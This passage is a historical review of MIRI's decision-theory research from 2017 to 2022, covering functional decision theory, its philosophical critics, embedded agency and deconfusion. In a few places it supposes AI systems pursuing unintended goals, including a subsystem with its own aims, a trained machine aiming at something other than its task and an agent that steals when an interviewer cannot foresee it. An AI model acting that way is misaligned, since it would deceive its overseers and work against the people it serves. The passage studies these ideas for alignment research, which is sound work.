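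Soares's 2017 argument differs from the one in the companion paper. In the paper, an agent that follows CDT loses a particular sum to a particular blackmailer, and readers can check each step. In the 2017 reply, the benefit is general understanding, and Soares did not explain how a theory of counterfactuals would help anyone notice that a machine was lying. The reply came closer to what MIRI would soon call deconfusion. Rice and Manheim later complained, in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs* (2022), that MIRI's supporters did not always say which argument they were relying on. The conclusion hardly softened. Dewey understood Soares and Yudkowsky to believe that catastrophe was very likely without significant progress on many HRAD problems, unless someone found another approach that they didn't yet know of.

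The reply answers part of Dewey's objection. Soares agreed that complete theories like AIXI had done little for real systems, and explained that AIXI mostly combined ideas that AI researchers already had. He offered Bayesian probability and Pearl's work on causality as better models for what MIRI hoped to produce, since engineers use them to justify and check their methods without deriving a whole system from them. Another participant in the discussion gave the example of programs that run several processes at once. These tend to fail when two processes change the same data, or when each waits forever for the other. Engineers can use a special logic to state requirements such as "any process that asks for a resource eventually gets it", and then check the design against them. The logic doesn't describe the whole program, but it helps where intuition is least reliable. Decision theory could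 be useful in the same partial way, even for a messy system.

Dewey had also asked for evidence that this was likely, and had said what would change his mind. He thought that if HRAD was going to help with advanced AI, some of its early results should already help with existing systems. AlphaGo constantly estimates the results of calculations too long to finish, so he suggested trying to use MIRI's ideas about logical uncertainty to find out how such programs might fail. Soares had no such example. He could cite the usefulness of Bayes's and Pearl's theories, but their success didn't answer Dewey's question about whether MIRI's would succeed.

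The general usefulness of HRAD also doesn't answer Dewey, who was comparing it with other research. He had already granted that it might help and had estimated the chance. To raise that estimate, MIRI would have had to show that learning from people was likely to fail, or that its own topics gave more understanding for the effort than studying trained systems directly. Soares thought the alternatives looked harder than MIRI's approach, but he said his disagreement with Open Philanthropy's advisers came largely from "diverging inchoate mathematical intuitions". He and Dewey said they would keep discussing it.

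## 2017 to 2019: philosophers ask what question was being answered

Dewey admired MIRI's decision theory as philosophy but noticed that few professional philosophers took it up. In 2017 MIRI's researchers wrote two papers for them. Soares wrote the first, *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020), with the academic philosopher Ben Levinstein. MIRI announced it in March, claiming that its new theory gained more utility than every earlier theory in every problem considered. *The Journal of Philosophy* accepted a revised version in 2019 and published it in May 2020, with an abstract that no longer called the counterexamples to CDT and EDT "fatal". Yudkowsky and Soares released the second, longer paper, *Functional Decision Theory*, in October 2017, and it had more difficulty with referees.

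### The rule and the test

Both papers defend functional decision theory (FDT). Under FDT, an agent chooses as if it were fixing the output of the function that its decision computes. It picks the output that would turn out best if everything that depends on the function changed as well. A copy of the agent depends on the function, and so does a predictor's accurate model of the agent, but the lesion in the smoking problem doesn't. An FDT agent therefore takes one box in Newcomb's problem and also smokes. Gibbard and Harper had argued that no rational agent could consistently do both.

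The main argument of Yudkowsky and Soares is that agents who follow FDT end up richer. They apply it even to a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts the million in box B if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. An agent who sees the million takes both boxes under CDT or EDT, but only box B under FDT. If the predictor is as accurate as in the original problem, agents who follow CDT or EDT win on average about what two-boxers win there, and agents who follow FDT win about what one-boxers do, which is far more. The problem has the same structure as Parfit's desert story, in which many people think the man should pay the driver.

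The title of the other paper comes from a story about a man who meets Death in Damascus, hears that Death will come for him tomorrow, and flees to Aleppo, where Death was expecting him. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, Death predicts perfectly where the agent will be, survival is worth $1,000,000 and fleeing costs $1,000. An FDT agent stays and saves the $1,000. A CDT agent that expects to stay calculates that it would probably survive in Aleppo, but once it expects to flee, it calculates that it would probably survive in Damascus. Wherever it settles, it acts as if it had at least a 50% chance of surviving. It would therefore refuse to pay $1 for a truly random coin that Death can't predict, though tossing the coin would give it a real 50% chance.

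Yudkowsky and Soares limited their claim to fair problems, as Yudkowsky had in 2010. In a fair problem, the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how it behaves in the problem at hand. They had not constructed an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival, but they couldn't define fairness precisely either. For example, a game could punish anyone who takes the action that a copy of a particular FDT agent would take. That agent would always lose while others might win, yet the game responds only to what the players do.

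### A box with a bomb in it

Wolfgang Schwarz refereed *Functional Decision Theory* for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions. The editors rejected the paper because it had already been through one round. Schwarz then published his criticisms in *On Functional Decision Theory*. In September 2019, the philosopher William MacAskill published *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. It gives the best-known counterexample to the theory, which he calls Bomb.

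The last person in the universe must take one of two open boxes. Taking Right costs $100. Taking Left is free, but she can see that it contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death. A predictor, now long dead, simulated her to find out which box she would take. If the simulation took Right, the predictor put the bomb in Left, and otherwise put nothing there. The predictor makes a mistake once in a trillion trillion cases. The person choosing knows that nobody will ever predict her behaviour again.

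CDT and EDT both tell her to pay the $100. FDT tells her to take Left. It compares what would happen to an agent who gave each answer on seeing a bomb:

- An agent who would take Right almost certainly finds a bomb in Left and pays $100.
- An agent who would take Left almost certainly finds it empty and pays nothing. Once in 10²⁴ cases she finds a bomb and burns to death.

Taking Left is better by this reckoning unless she values her life at more than $100 × 10²⁴, or $10²⁶, which is roughly a trillion times what the whole world produces in a year. (The simulation has to see a bomb too. If it saw an empty box, it would take Left whatever the agent does on seeing a bomb, and FDT would tell her to take Right.)

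MacAskill thinks FDT's recommendation in Bomb breaks a basic constraint on any decision theory, which he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this constraint, someone who is certain what each option will bring should take the best one. The agent in Bomb is certain, but FDT recommends that she die to save $100.

Yudkowsky and Soares had accepted a milder case of the same kind. Their blackmailer threatens $1,000,000 of damage, demands $1,000, and wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of the people who would refuse. A policy of refusing therefore costs $900 on average, less than the $1,000 demanded, so an agent that follows FDT refuses even after it has received the letter and is certain to lose the million by refusing. It would pay if the error rate were above 0.1%. Yudkowsky and Soares granted that people would find the refusal odd, but replied that an agent who chooses this way tends to do better.

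### Better off by which measure?

Schwarz called FDT's recommendations in such cases insane, though he conceded that neither side could prove its judgement from neutral premises. He therefore examined the claim that FDT makes people better off. Once the blackmail letter has arrived, a person who pays does far better than one who refuses, and when both transparent boxes are full, a person who takes both does better than one who leaves one behind. People who follow FDT do better only if one also counts how often each kind of person gets a letter or finds a million dollars.

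Schwarz thought it made sense to count this, and called it the question an engineer would ask when choosing a decision rule for an agent's whole life. But the engineer's answer depends on the environment. If somebody offers good options to CDT agents and bad ones to FDT agents, the engineer should not build an FDT agent. When a reader objected that the bad cases for FDT are rarer, Schwarz answered that he would rather compare theories across a wide range of problems, regardless of how the agent came to face them. He thought selfish agents generally do better with CDT by that measure.

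He also devised a case, Procreation, in which FDT seems to do worse by either measure. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, and has reason to believe his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. The man would rather be miserable than never have existed. If FDT recommended childlessness, his father would probably have had no children, so FDT tells him to have children. A man who follows CDT stays childless and is happier.

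Appealing to fairness does not settle this, because causal decision theorists have their own standard of fairness, by which Newcomb's problem is unfair. Schwarz concluded that nobody had an independent criterion by which FDT always outperforms its rivals on fair problems.

### The undefined part

Other criticisms concern whether FDT is defined precisely enough to test. The philosopher Hilary Greaves said in a podcast interview that people had not written up functional, timeless and updateless decision theory with the precision and rigour of the literature on CDT and EDT. She wasn't sure whether these theories amounted to a competitor or only to intriguing ideas that might one day lead to one.

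In his report, Schwarz pointed out that while an agent following FDT supposes that its function gives a different output, it presumably stays certain of the axioms of arithmetic, which entail that the supposition is false. Its probabilities are then incoherent, but the paper relies on a theorem that assumes they are coherent. Schwarz also asked whether an agent that supposes FDT gives a different answer in one problem must also suppose different answers in others. If so, it might choose a bad act in one problem because of the benefits of a similar act in another.

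MacAskill doubted that there is a fact about whether two things run the same function. He imagined a foreign calculator identical to ours, except that it shows a minus sign where ours shows none and omits it where ours shows one. If its users read the minus sign as we do, it calculates the negative of each sum. If they use the sign to mean "positive", it runs the same algorithm as ours. The physical machine is the same either way, so MacAskill thinks which algorithm it runs depends on how people choose to interpret it. Whether a predictor is running the agent's algorithm would then also depend on interpretation, and so would how many boxes the agent should take.

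A predictor might not run anything like the agent's algorithm. MacAskill supposes that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, and that the predictor only asks people where they come from. FDT seems to treat this as mere correlation and recommend taking both boxes, though it was meant to explain why taking one box is right. He says FDT is more a "promissory note" than a theory until somebody explains what depends on what.

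Abram Demski, a MIRI researcher, answered many of these points in comments on MacAskill's critique. He wasn't sure one should take only one box against such a crude predictor, and he said FDT was partly vague by design because it was an umbrella term for several theories. He agreed that defining logical counterfactuals was a serious difficulty, one that would seem damning if any other approach could avoid it. But he doubted any could, and thought defenders of CDT and EDT had merely ignored the problem.

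### Judging acts and judging agents

MacAskill's main objection is that FDT and CDT answer different questions. He distinguishes a criterion of rightness, which determines whether an act was right, from a decision procedure, which is a method for choosing. In chess, whoever checkmates the other player wins, but someone who knows only that will play badly and needs rules of thumb, such as not bringing the queen out too early. Philosophers propose CDT and EDT as criteria for judging acts. When Yudkowsky and Soares say that agents who follow FDT get richer, they are mostly comparing procedures. MacAskill found it odd that they treated the three theories as rivals.

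A causal decision theorist can answer the question about agents too. Under what MacAskill calls Global CDT, one judges everything by what it causes, including acts, characters and rules. Defecting is then the right act in a prisoner's dilemma, but a cooperative character may be the right one to have if other people can recognize it. The same applies to blackmail and to the man in the desert. A programmer who accepts CDT would therefore build a machine that uses a different decision theory, as Christiano had said, and a CDT machine would rewrite itself if it could. If MacAskill is right, MIRI's examples show that agents who always follow CDT do badly, which causal decision theorists could already explain.

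Demski thought it counted against CDT and EDT that they often recommend switching to FDT for later problems, whereas FDT recommends itself. He also denied that procedures, policies and acts can be judged separately, since the best procedure ought to follow the best policies, and these ought to recommend the best acts. MacAskill, however, compared CDT to utilitarianism. Utilitarians commonly accept that people who calculate the utility of everything they do will do less good, but don't think this refutes their theory.

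Demski compared the agent in Bomb to a gambler who takes a bet at a trillion trillion to one in her favour, loses, and complains that the bet no longer looks rational. He would judge a choice by the probabilities that define the problem, before anyone sees a bomb. By that standard, taking Left is best, but someone who accepts Guaranteed Payoffs will say that the agent has already lost the bet and is now deciding whether to die.

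A member of MIRI's staff argued against Guaranteed Payoffs with a less extreme bet. A predictor offers to toss a fair coin, paying the agent $2 if it calls correctly and collecting $1 if it doesn't. She pays only if she predicts that the agent would pay after losing. An agent who accepts the principle never pays after losing, because by then it is certain that paying would leave it $1 poorer. The predictor therefore never pays that agent when it wins, while an agent who would pay gains 50 cents a toss on average. MacAskill can agree that it is better to be the second agent, because the example shows that following his principle earns less from this bet, but not that paying after a loss is rational.

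### Putting theories to the test

In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Greene (2018) defends judging decision theories by their results. He thinks decision theorists should test which theory does best, as scientists test medicines, instead of deriving one from axioms. The result depends on what the test varies. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes does better if the test varies the act and holds the contents of the boxes fixed, but taking one box does better if it varies the agent's theory and lets the predictor respond to it.

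Both results describe what causes what, so Greene concludes that a person can favour taking one box and still define expected utility causally. On his account, the dispute is about whether to vary acts or theories. Gauthier, Meacham and Edward McClennen had proposed similar theories over the previous three decades. Schwarz complained that Yudkowsky and Soares had overlooked Gauthier's 1986 book *Morals by Agreement* and a closely related theory by Justin Fisher.

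Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, simulated competition between FDT and other decision theories, and argued that FDT also does well in classical game theory problems. Simulations like this make the theories more concrete, but the winner still depends on which problems the environment contains, as Schwarz pointed out. Winning also doesn't show that causal decision theorists are wrong about what makes an act rational.

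### What an engineer would need to know

Yudkowsky and Soares suggested that FDT might be the correct theory of rational choice, but they also repeated MIRI's practical argument from 2014, that AI systems will often face Newcomb-like problems. That argument would be a reason to care about how a machine chooses even if Schwarz and MacAskill were right about rational acts. For example, a programmer could think it insane to take the box containing the bomb and still want a machine that refuses blackmail.

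MIRI's rationale therefore holds even if FDT is not the true theory of rationality, and Bomb matters much less to it. Another commenter on MacAskill's critique pointed out that the example appeals to a special kind of selfishness, in which the agent cares about what happens to her but not about what happens to a simulation of her or to people like her. Humans plausibly have such values, but there seems to be no point in giving them to an AI. Its builders would worry instead that a machine mistakenly sure that its predictor is reliable could do something catastrophic to save a small amount.

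A causal decision theorist would build a slightly different theory from FDT into a machine, because she would judge the machine by its effects from the moment she built it. If she were designing the son in Procreation, his father would already have made his choice, so she would want the son to stay childless. This difference is probably small for AI, since most predictions about a machine will depend on code its programmers have yet to write.

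Giving up the philosophical claim still weakens MIRI's case. If builders who follow CDT would already choose not to build it into an AI, they can see the problem without a new theory of rationality, and MIRI has to show that they need one to solve it. MacAskill expected that they wouldn't need one. He thought the best answer to "what should we code into an AI?" would be far messier than CDT, EDT or FDT, and would depend heavily on facts about the world and the machine's computing power. That sounds more like engineering than philosophy, and it fits MIRI's plan no better than it fits Christiano's plan of training machines to reason in ways people approve of.

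A list of good habits would not cover problems that nobody foresaw, however. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) makes this objection to Global CDT, because people form their dispositions and rules with only some situations in mind. It proposes a single commitment to act as one would have wanted to bind oneself to act. This commitment gives the same recommendations as FDT without claiming that the acts are rational, so a causal decision theorist could adopt it. But anyone who adopts it still needs to know what would have happened if they had committed differently, including what other agents like them would have done.

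The criticisms of FDT's vagueness therefore matter more to an engineer than to a philosopher. A philosopher can argue about whether to take one box without defining what it means for a function to give a different output, but an engineer who wants a machine to reason this way has to define it, and in 2019 nobody could. MIRI could fairly cite this gap as a reason for more research on counterfactuals, although there was no assurance that the research would produce a usable rule.

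## 2018: decision theory as one part of embedded agency

By 2018, MIRI's researchers treated the puzzle about counterfactuals as a problem for more than decision theory. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) traces it, along with most of MIRI's other open problems, to the assumption that an agent is separate from the world it acts on. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant first released the text in 2018 as a series of posts, with one version hand-drawn. MIRI (2018) called the series its new core introduction to agent foundations, and the two researchers expanded it substantially in August 2020.

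### Inside and outside the game

Demski and Garrabrant begin with Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so he can treat it as a function from button presses to pictures. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. He may not know which game this is, but he knows what each possible game would do if he pressed a given button. Because he is outside the game, he never has to think about himself.

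AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theory of an ideal agent, describes agents like Alexei. No computer could run AIXI, but a computer could simulate any world it reasons about, so AIXI is computationally more powerful than those worlds. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like these dualistic, and Shannon's ideal chess player is another example.

Emmy lives in the environment she is trying to change. She wants to choose the best action, but which action she chooses is one more fact about that environment. Demski and Garrabrant feel that AIXI lets them understand how Alexei works, and they want to understand Emmy equally well. She differs from him in four ways:

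- She has no well-defined channels through which the world reaches her and she reaches it.
- She is smaller than her environment.
- She can reason about herself and improve herself.
- She consists of the same sort of parts as everything around her.

Each difference raises a group of problems, though Demski and Garrabrant warn that the four groups are connected. For example, if an environment much larger than Emmy contains copies of her, it is unclear which actions count as hers.

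Decision theory is the cluster of problems about how to act. Most optimization methods take a function from actions to scores and pick the action with the highest score. Alexei has such a function, but Emmy doesn't, because she is part of the world she acts on.

The problem of embedded world-models concerns how an agent thinks about the world. In standard Bayesian reasoning, an agent starts with a list of possible worlds and rules out those that conflict with what it sees. Emmy can't store even one complete world. If the true world isn't on her list, her beliefs may swing back and forth forever, and her estimates may be arbitrarily bad. Her model also has to include herself. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to mapping an unfinished road whose builders will look at the map and then build the road somewhere else, so no map can be right.

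Robust delegation covers what happens when Emmy improves herself or builds a helper. She has all the power at first, because she decides what the successor will be like, but in another sense the successor has all the power, because it will be much more intelligent. She may also not know exactly what she wants, and optimization magnifies small differences between what she asks for and what she wants. This problem is called Goodhart's law. In one version of it, somebody who notices that people carry umbrellas when it rains might try to make it rain by carrying one. Demski and Garrabrant say that the only way to avoid such mistakes is to get counterfactuals right, which is a problem in decision theory.

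The problem of subsystem alignment arises because Emmy, the embedded agent, is made of parts that may work against her. If she is building a house, she shouldn't create a subsystem whose only goal is to build stairs. She could also create a dangerous subsystem by accident, since a wide enough search for solutions may find one that pursues its own goals. Evolution, for example, selected organisms for reproduction and produced humans, who want many other things.

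Demski and Garrabrant also drew a new argument against relying on tests from this last cluster. Suppose a program must only ever print 1, a single 0 would be a catastrophe, and nobody can read the code. Some programs print 1 for a very long time before they print 0. To be certain that an arbitrary program of a given length will never print 0, one would have to watch it for a time that grows faster than any computable function of that length. This argument is more rigorous than the 2014 agenda's story about the circuit that turned into a radio, but it applies only to programs that nobody can inspect.

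### Five dollars or ten

In Demski and Garrabrant's main example in decision theory, an agent that cares only about money can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. The example involves no predictors, copies or blackmailers. Benja Fallenstein had described this five-and-ten problem in a 2013 technical note, but the 2014 agenda's public case didn't include it.

The agent is a program, A(), and the world is another program, U(), which returns the value of the bill that the agent takes. Each has access to the other's code. The agent spends a long time looking for proofs of statements of the form "if A() takes the $5, then U() returns x, and if A() takes the $10, then U() returns y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

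If the agent searches for long enough, it always takes the $5, even though the design looks safe because taking the $5 never pays more. The proof uses Löb's theorem, by which a system that proves "if this statement is provable, it is true" also proves the statement. Let P be the statement "if A() takes the $5, then U() returns 5, and if A() takes the $10, then U() returns 0".

1. Suppose that P has a proof. The agent will eventually find it, and since 5 is greater than 0, the agent will take the $5.
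2. U() then returns 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The agent doesn't take the $10, so the second half of P is true as well, because its "if" part is false.
4. So if P has a proof, P is true. The agent's proof system can follow this reasoning, so it proves "if P is provable, then P".
5. By Löb's theorem, the system therefore proves P. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

The same theorem that lets two FairBots cooperate thus costs this agent $5. The agent makes no logical mistake, since P is true. It takes the $5 because it can prove that taking the $10 would pay nothing, and it can prove this only because it takes the $5. Learning more or thinking longer doesn't help, because the proof remains valid.

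The result is partly due to the agent's design, as Demski and Garrabrant acknowledge. The agent takes the $5 if it finds a certain kind of proof and the $10 by default, and that asymmetry decides the outcome. Proof-based UDT, which has its own problems with spurious proofs, looks first for proofs of the best outcome and would take the $10. The agent could also accept any proof about both bills, shortest first, and take whichever bill the proof shows to be worth more. In this world the shortest proof is not spurious, so the agent takes the $10.

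But if someone replaces U() with a much more complicated program that provably does the same thing, the genuine proof gets longer because it has to work through the complications. The spurious proof depends only on the agent not taking the $10, so it stays about as short as before, and the agent finds it first. The repair therefore works in a toy world but can fail in a complicated one, where agents would need it.

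### Asking "what if" from the inside

An agent that uses probabilities instead of proofs has a similar problem, since EDT's formula divides by zero for any action that the agent knows it won't take.

Demski and Garrabrant argue that uncertainty doesn't necessarily remove the problem. People often suggest that a real machine would never be certain, because its hardware might fail, but an agent 95% sure of being in a five-and-ten problem can have the same trouble within that 95%. Uncertainty also doesn't guarantee sensible expectations about the other actions, as Yudkowsky and Soares showed with their cosmic ray case.

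Another remedy, epsilon-exploration, has the agent occasionally do something it wouldn't otherwise do and learn from the result. An agent that faced the five-and-ten problem 10,000 times and took the other bill 1% of the time would have about 100 chances to discover what that bill was worth. This works only if the agent can't predict when it will explore. Otherwise it could treat exploration as a special case and ignore what it had learned.

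An agent can also learn the wrong thing from exploration. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying to be a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its code. If the agent steals only as a rare, random experiment, the interviewer may not foresee the theft or may not mind a single anomaly, so the agent profits from stealing. If it steals as a matter of policy, the interviewer sees this and won't hire it. Exploration shows the agent only what happens when it steals unpredictably, but it needs to know what would happen if stealing were its policy.

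The problem seems easy to a reader, who can see at once that the $10 is the better choice. Demski and Garrabrant think this is because the reader is in Alexei's position. Anyone who describes a decision problem and then tries out different agents in it has already separated the agent from the rest of the world, leaving an agent-shaped hole. Demski and Garrabrant call this "most of the work", and Emmy has to do it herself from inside the world.

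"Embedded Agency" considered whether there might be no correct counterfactuals to find, and conceded that "maybe we *are* fooling ourselves". But intelligent agents do make decisions somehow, and calling counterfactuals subjective doesn't explain how. People can make decisions even when they reason about themselves. A woman who knows she will take the $10 might conclude that she could take the $5 only if she had gone blind. The prediction is absurd, but she still sees that taking the $5 would be worse. The formal agent's expectations about the $10 are equally absurd, and they lead it to take the $5.

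The example therefore shows only that a competent decision-maker can't be using the "if" of standard logic or some obvious substitutes for it. It doesn't show that a real machine would ever fail to take the $10, and Demski and Garrabrant say they don't expect intelligent machines to have much trouble of this kind. People who have never heard of Löb's theorem take the $10, so a designer might build a competent agent without understanding how it makes its decisions.

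### Copies, secrets and logical updatelessness

*Embedded Agency* presents Newcomb's problem and the game against a copy as harder versions of the five-and-ten problem, which it covers first. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent has to separate itself from the rest of the world, but in a Newcomb-like problem the world also contains other things that closely resemble the agent. If two copies of Emmy, the embedded agent, run the same code, each might think she controls both. Emmy should presumably have less control over a rough model of herself than over an exact copy, but nobody can say how much less.

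According to *Updates and additions to "Embedded Agency"*, the original 2018 text gave Newcomb-like problems only a few sentences, and the revision gave them a full section. Even the longer version contains none of the three blackmail cases from 2014, and it mentions extortion only as one item in a list. It still includes predictors because a world big enough to contain Emmy can also contain something that models her. Demski and Garrabrant point out that such a predictor could steer her by choosing which predictions to tell her, but that she can limit this by choosing in advance how she will respond to each one.

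The most developed example of choosing responses in advance is a card game. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability, p, that it is high, and the rules reward him for honesty. Alice loses p² dollars. She plays only once. Bob reasons well about her but is in another room and can't see her face.

If Alice shows a low card, p is 0 and she loses nothing, so an agent that chooses after seeing the card will show it. But Bob knows this about her, so if she hides a card, he concludes that it is high and she loses $1. Showing only low cards therefore loses her an average of 50 cents a game. If she never shows a card, Bob says 50% and she loses 25 cents whatever she has drawn. Before the draw, she would want to commit to never showing a card, and under UDT she follows that policy even when she holds a low card.

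The card game has the same structure as the coin bet, usually called counterfactual mugging, that a member of MIRI's staff used against Guaranteed Payoffs. The card game makes a better case for UDT, because Bob only has to be a decent judge of how Alice thinks, and the benefit, being able to keep a secret, is an ordinary one. A causal decision theorist will still say that Alice should show the low card once she has it, just as he recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

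However, UDT is a problem for an embedded agent because it has the agent do what its earlier self would have wanted, which assumes that the earlier self could foresee every situation. Alexei's earlier self could, since he starts out with every possible game in his head, but Emmy thinks of new possibilities as she goes along that her earlier self never considered. UDT also gives the harder calculation to the earlier, less capable self. With three actions and ten possible observations, an agent that waits for its observation chooses among three options, while an agent that chooses a policy in advance chooses among 3¹⁰, or 59,049.

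The problem is harder when the agent learns a mathematical fact. Suppose a predictor settles the coin bet by whether some distant digit of pi is odd or even. An agent that can't yet calculate the digit gives each answer a probability of 50% and would like to accept. Later it calculates the digit and finds that it has lost. To pay as it would have promised, it has to set aside a fact that it has proved while still relying on the rest of its arithmetic. Ordinary UDT doesn't help, because it assumes that the agent knew the digit from the start. Demski and Garrabrant use the term "logical updatelessness" for the general problem of combining UDT with uncertainty about logical facts, and they list it with logical counterfactuals among the major open problems in decision theory. It is also a problem of robust delegation, since the agent's earlier, more limited self is trying to bind its more capable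 later self.

### From six topics to four clusters

Demski and Garrabrant describe their research directions as "largely a refactoring" of the 2014 agenda. In programming, refactoring means reorganizing code without changing what it does. MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) explains what happened to the old categories.

| 2014 topic | 2018 cluster |
|---|---|
| Decision theory | Decision theory |
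| Realistic world-models | Embedded world-models |
| Logical uncertainty | Embedded world-models |
| Vingean reflection | Robust delegation |
| Corrigibility | Robust delegation |
| Value learning | Robust delegation |
| (none) | Subsystem alignment |

The plan also had a category called "other", mainly for progress on the machine learning agenda that had little connection with agent foundations.

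Soares and Fallenstein had already described a smarter-than-human agent as "embedded within and computed by a complex universe", and had defined decision theory as the search for the best action available to an agent embedded in an environment. Demski and Garrabrant applied the idea of embedding to every topic, which changed how the topics were grouped. In 2014, Vingean reflection was part of making an agent reliable, while corrigibility and value learning concerned what people wanted from it. In 2018, a machine that trusts its successor and a person who trusts a machine were both cases of robust delegation, so alignment, the purpose of the whole 2014 agenda, became one example within that cluster.

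The main addition in 2018 was subsystem alignment, which dealt with the danger that a machine would contain another agent. In 2014, the danger from inside a machine was mainly that it would have the wrong goals or a bad way of making decisions.

The 2018 lists omit the 2014 draft's question of how to give a machine an incentive to have little impact on the world. They include corrigibility, but it has no section of its own. Demski and Garrabrant also left out the four criteria for choosing problems and the warning that a machine which reasons causally might behave badly even if it were otherwise aligned. Without that warning, the 2018 text identified no danger specific to decision theory.

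Faster progress doesn't explain decision theory's place in the plan. MIRI rated its progress in each area from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable"). Decision theory scored 3 in 2015, 2016 and 2017, and Garrabrant, who had taken over the predictions from Soares, expected another 3 in 2018. Logical uncertainty and world-models together had scored 5, 5 and 2. MIRI had correctly predicted decision theory's score in each of those three years, but its forecasts for other areas were much less accurate. In 2016, for example, it expected more progress in error tolerance and value specification than in Vingean reflection, and the opposite happened.

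### Why they called them puzzles

MIRI's *Embedded Curiosities* (2018), the conclusion to the series, explained the change of approach. It said that most people working on updateless decision theory or subsystem alignment still did so because of the risks from AI. They wanted the future builders of general AI to understand their systems and depend less on trial and error. But the arguments about whether anybody needs a particular insight are long, and the series had presented the problems as an "intellectual puzzle" without trying to settle those arguments.

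Demski and Garrabrant had a reason for this besides saving space. When researchers present such problems as steps towards safety, readers tend to assume that each unsolved problem would lead to a particular disaster. The two said that in most cases they had no such disaster in mind. They weren't imagining, for example, that real systems would be "too Bayesian" and cause harm because nobody had corrected the theory. In the paper's conclusion, they made the same point about systems being "bad at counterfactuals".

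The 2014 agenda had warned about this same fault, reasoning badly about counterfactuals, and the companion paper had shown a machine losing $100 million because of it. Demski and Garrabrant don't say this argument was wrong, but MIRI's main introduction to the subject no longer depended on it. A reader who thought nobody would ever blackmail a superintelligence with its old source code could now agree with everything in the text.

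Demski and Garrabrant also argue that our basic concepts of agency must be wrong, because the concepts stop working when the agent is part of the world. They think people who try to build powerful systems with those concepts will be in a "bad position" and probably won't correct the concepts just by trying to make systems more capable. The five-and-ten problem is good evidence that the concepts are wrong. But Demski and Garrabrant barely argue that the builders will be in a bad position, and they weaken that claim by mentioning that evolution produced human brains by brute-force search without understanding agency. They could reply that evolution also failed to make people care about reproduction above all else, so its success is a poor model for anyone who wants to control the result.

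The 2018 position mostly repeats one of the three claims in MIRI's 2014 texts, that the puzzles are symptoms of how confused people are about what an agent is. It also includes a mild version of the claim that theory would make alignment easier, but not the claim that alignment is impossible without better decision theory. Soares had moved in this direction in his 2017 reply to Dewey, and Demski and Garrabrant made it a general principle that a research topic need not match a particular failure. They compared agent foundations to science and most other alignment research to engineering, because engineers work backwards from what a system must do, while they worked forwards from whatever confused them.

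Demski and Garrabrant saw a practical advantage in research led by curiosity. A researcher who needs each result to be useful for safety may be tempted to rely on shaky premises to reach a conclusion, while a curious one is more likely to recheck them. This is plausible, but working this way also makes the research harder to judge. If nobody expects a theory of counterfactuals to prevent any particular failure, then no particular failure, or absence of one, can show whether the theory was worth having. Demski and Garrabrant hoped to accumulate insights until alignment became "more manageable", but did not estimate how many they would need. When a reader of *Embedded Agents*, the opening post of the series, asked what percentage of the alignment problem embedded agency represented, the reply gave only a partial picture and avoided prescribing anything.

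## 2018 to 2022: deconfusion as the justification

Demski and Garrabrant presented their problems as puzzles and did not explain how solving them would make anyone safer. MIRI gave its answer in a November 2018 update that Nate Soares (2018), its executive director, prepared with several colleagues. He wrote that the work was meant to clear up people's confusion about ideas such as "alignment", so that whoever eventually built an aligned machine could see the problem. It was not meant to tell people directly how to build one.

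Soares called this deconfusion, which meant becoming able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His first example was infinity. At ten, he was confused about how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and about what happens when one subtracts infinity from both sides. The best mathematicians of 1700 were confused in the same way. By twenty he was no longer confused, despite being a lesser mathematician than they were, because Georg Cantor and others had since worked out concepts that any student can learn.

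Cantor held that two collections are the same size if their members can be paired off. If you add eight things to the counting numbers, you can pair the new things with 1 to 8 and each old number n with n + 8, and nothing is left over. So infinity plus 8 is still infinity. Subtracting infinity from infinity has no fixed answer, so the ten-year-old's second question was flawed. Taking away the even numbers leaves infinitely many numbers, while taking away every number above 8 leaves eight.

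Soares also described how Michael Faraday discovered a great deal about electricity and magnetism by intuition, which he could pass on only through hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell read them and condensed them into three lines of mathematics. Another example came from MIRI's own subject. In 1998, Soares said, people discussing the dangers of AI kept having the same arguments, with remarks such as "we could just unplug it". Twenty years later, a 14-year-old could skip those arguments by reading Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Soares thought machine learning scientists took the danger seriously only once the main people warning about it had stopped talking nonsense. That may be part of the explanation, but AI had also become much more capable in the meantime.

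### Building without understanding

Soares starts from the worry that people could reach general AI without knowing what they were doing. Evolution reached human intelligence that way, and, as Demski and Garrabrant also noted, the people it produced want many things besides reproduction. If researchers reach general AI by a similar search, such as large-scale gradient descent, the machine may do well at its training task while aiming at something else.

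To prevent this, they would have to know how to aim an optimizer at a chosen task, and a more powerful optimizer needs more precise aiming. Soares suspected that existing concepts of "optimization" and "aiming" were too imprecise for this, even in the hands of researchers who cared a lot about safety. Part of his evidence was that he would have to be careful not to talk nonsense if pressed to explain the two words. He concluded that researchers should repair the concepts first.

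Soares gave reasoning about the real world as an example of a concept that needs clarifying. Nobody worries that Deep Blue or AlphaGo will take over the world, however fast the computer, and one reason seems to be that these programs reason only about a board. Some dangers appear only when a machine reasons about the real world, but it is hard to say what that means. Prehistoric people reasoned well about the world without knowing that physical equations describe it. Soares asked why a hunter-gatherer's picture of a forest full of spirits should count as a representation of reality when a chessboard doesn't, and he suspected that even this question was confused.

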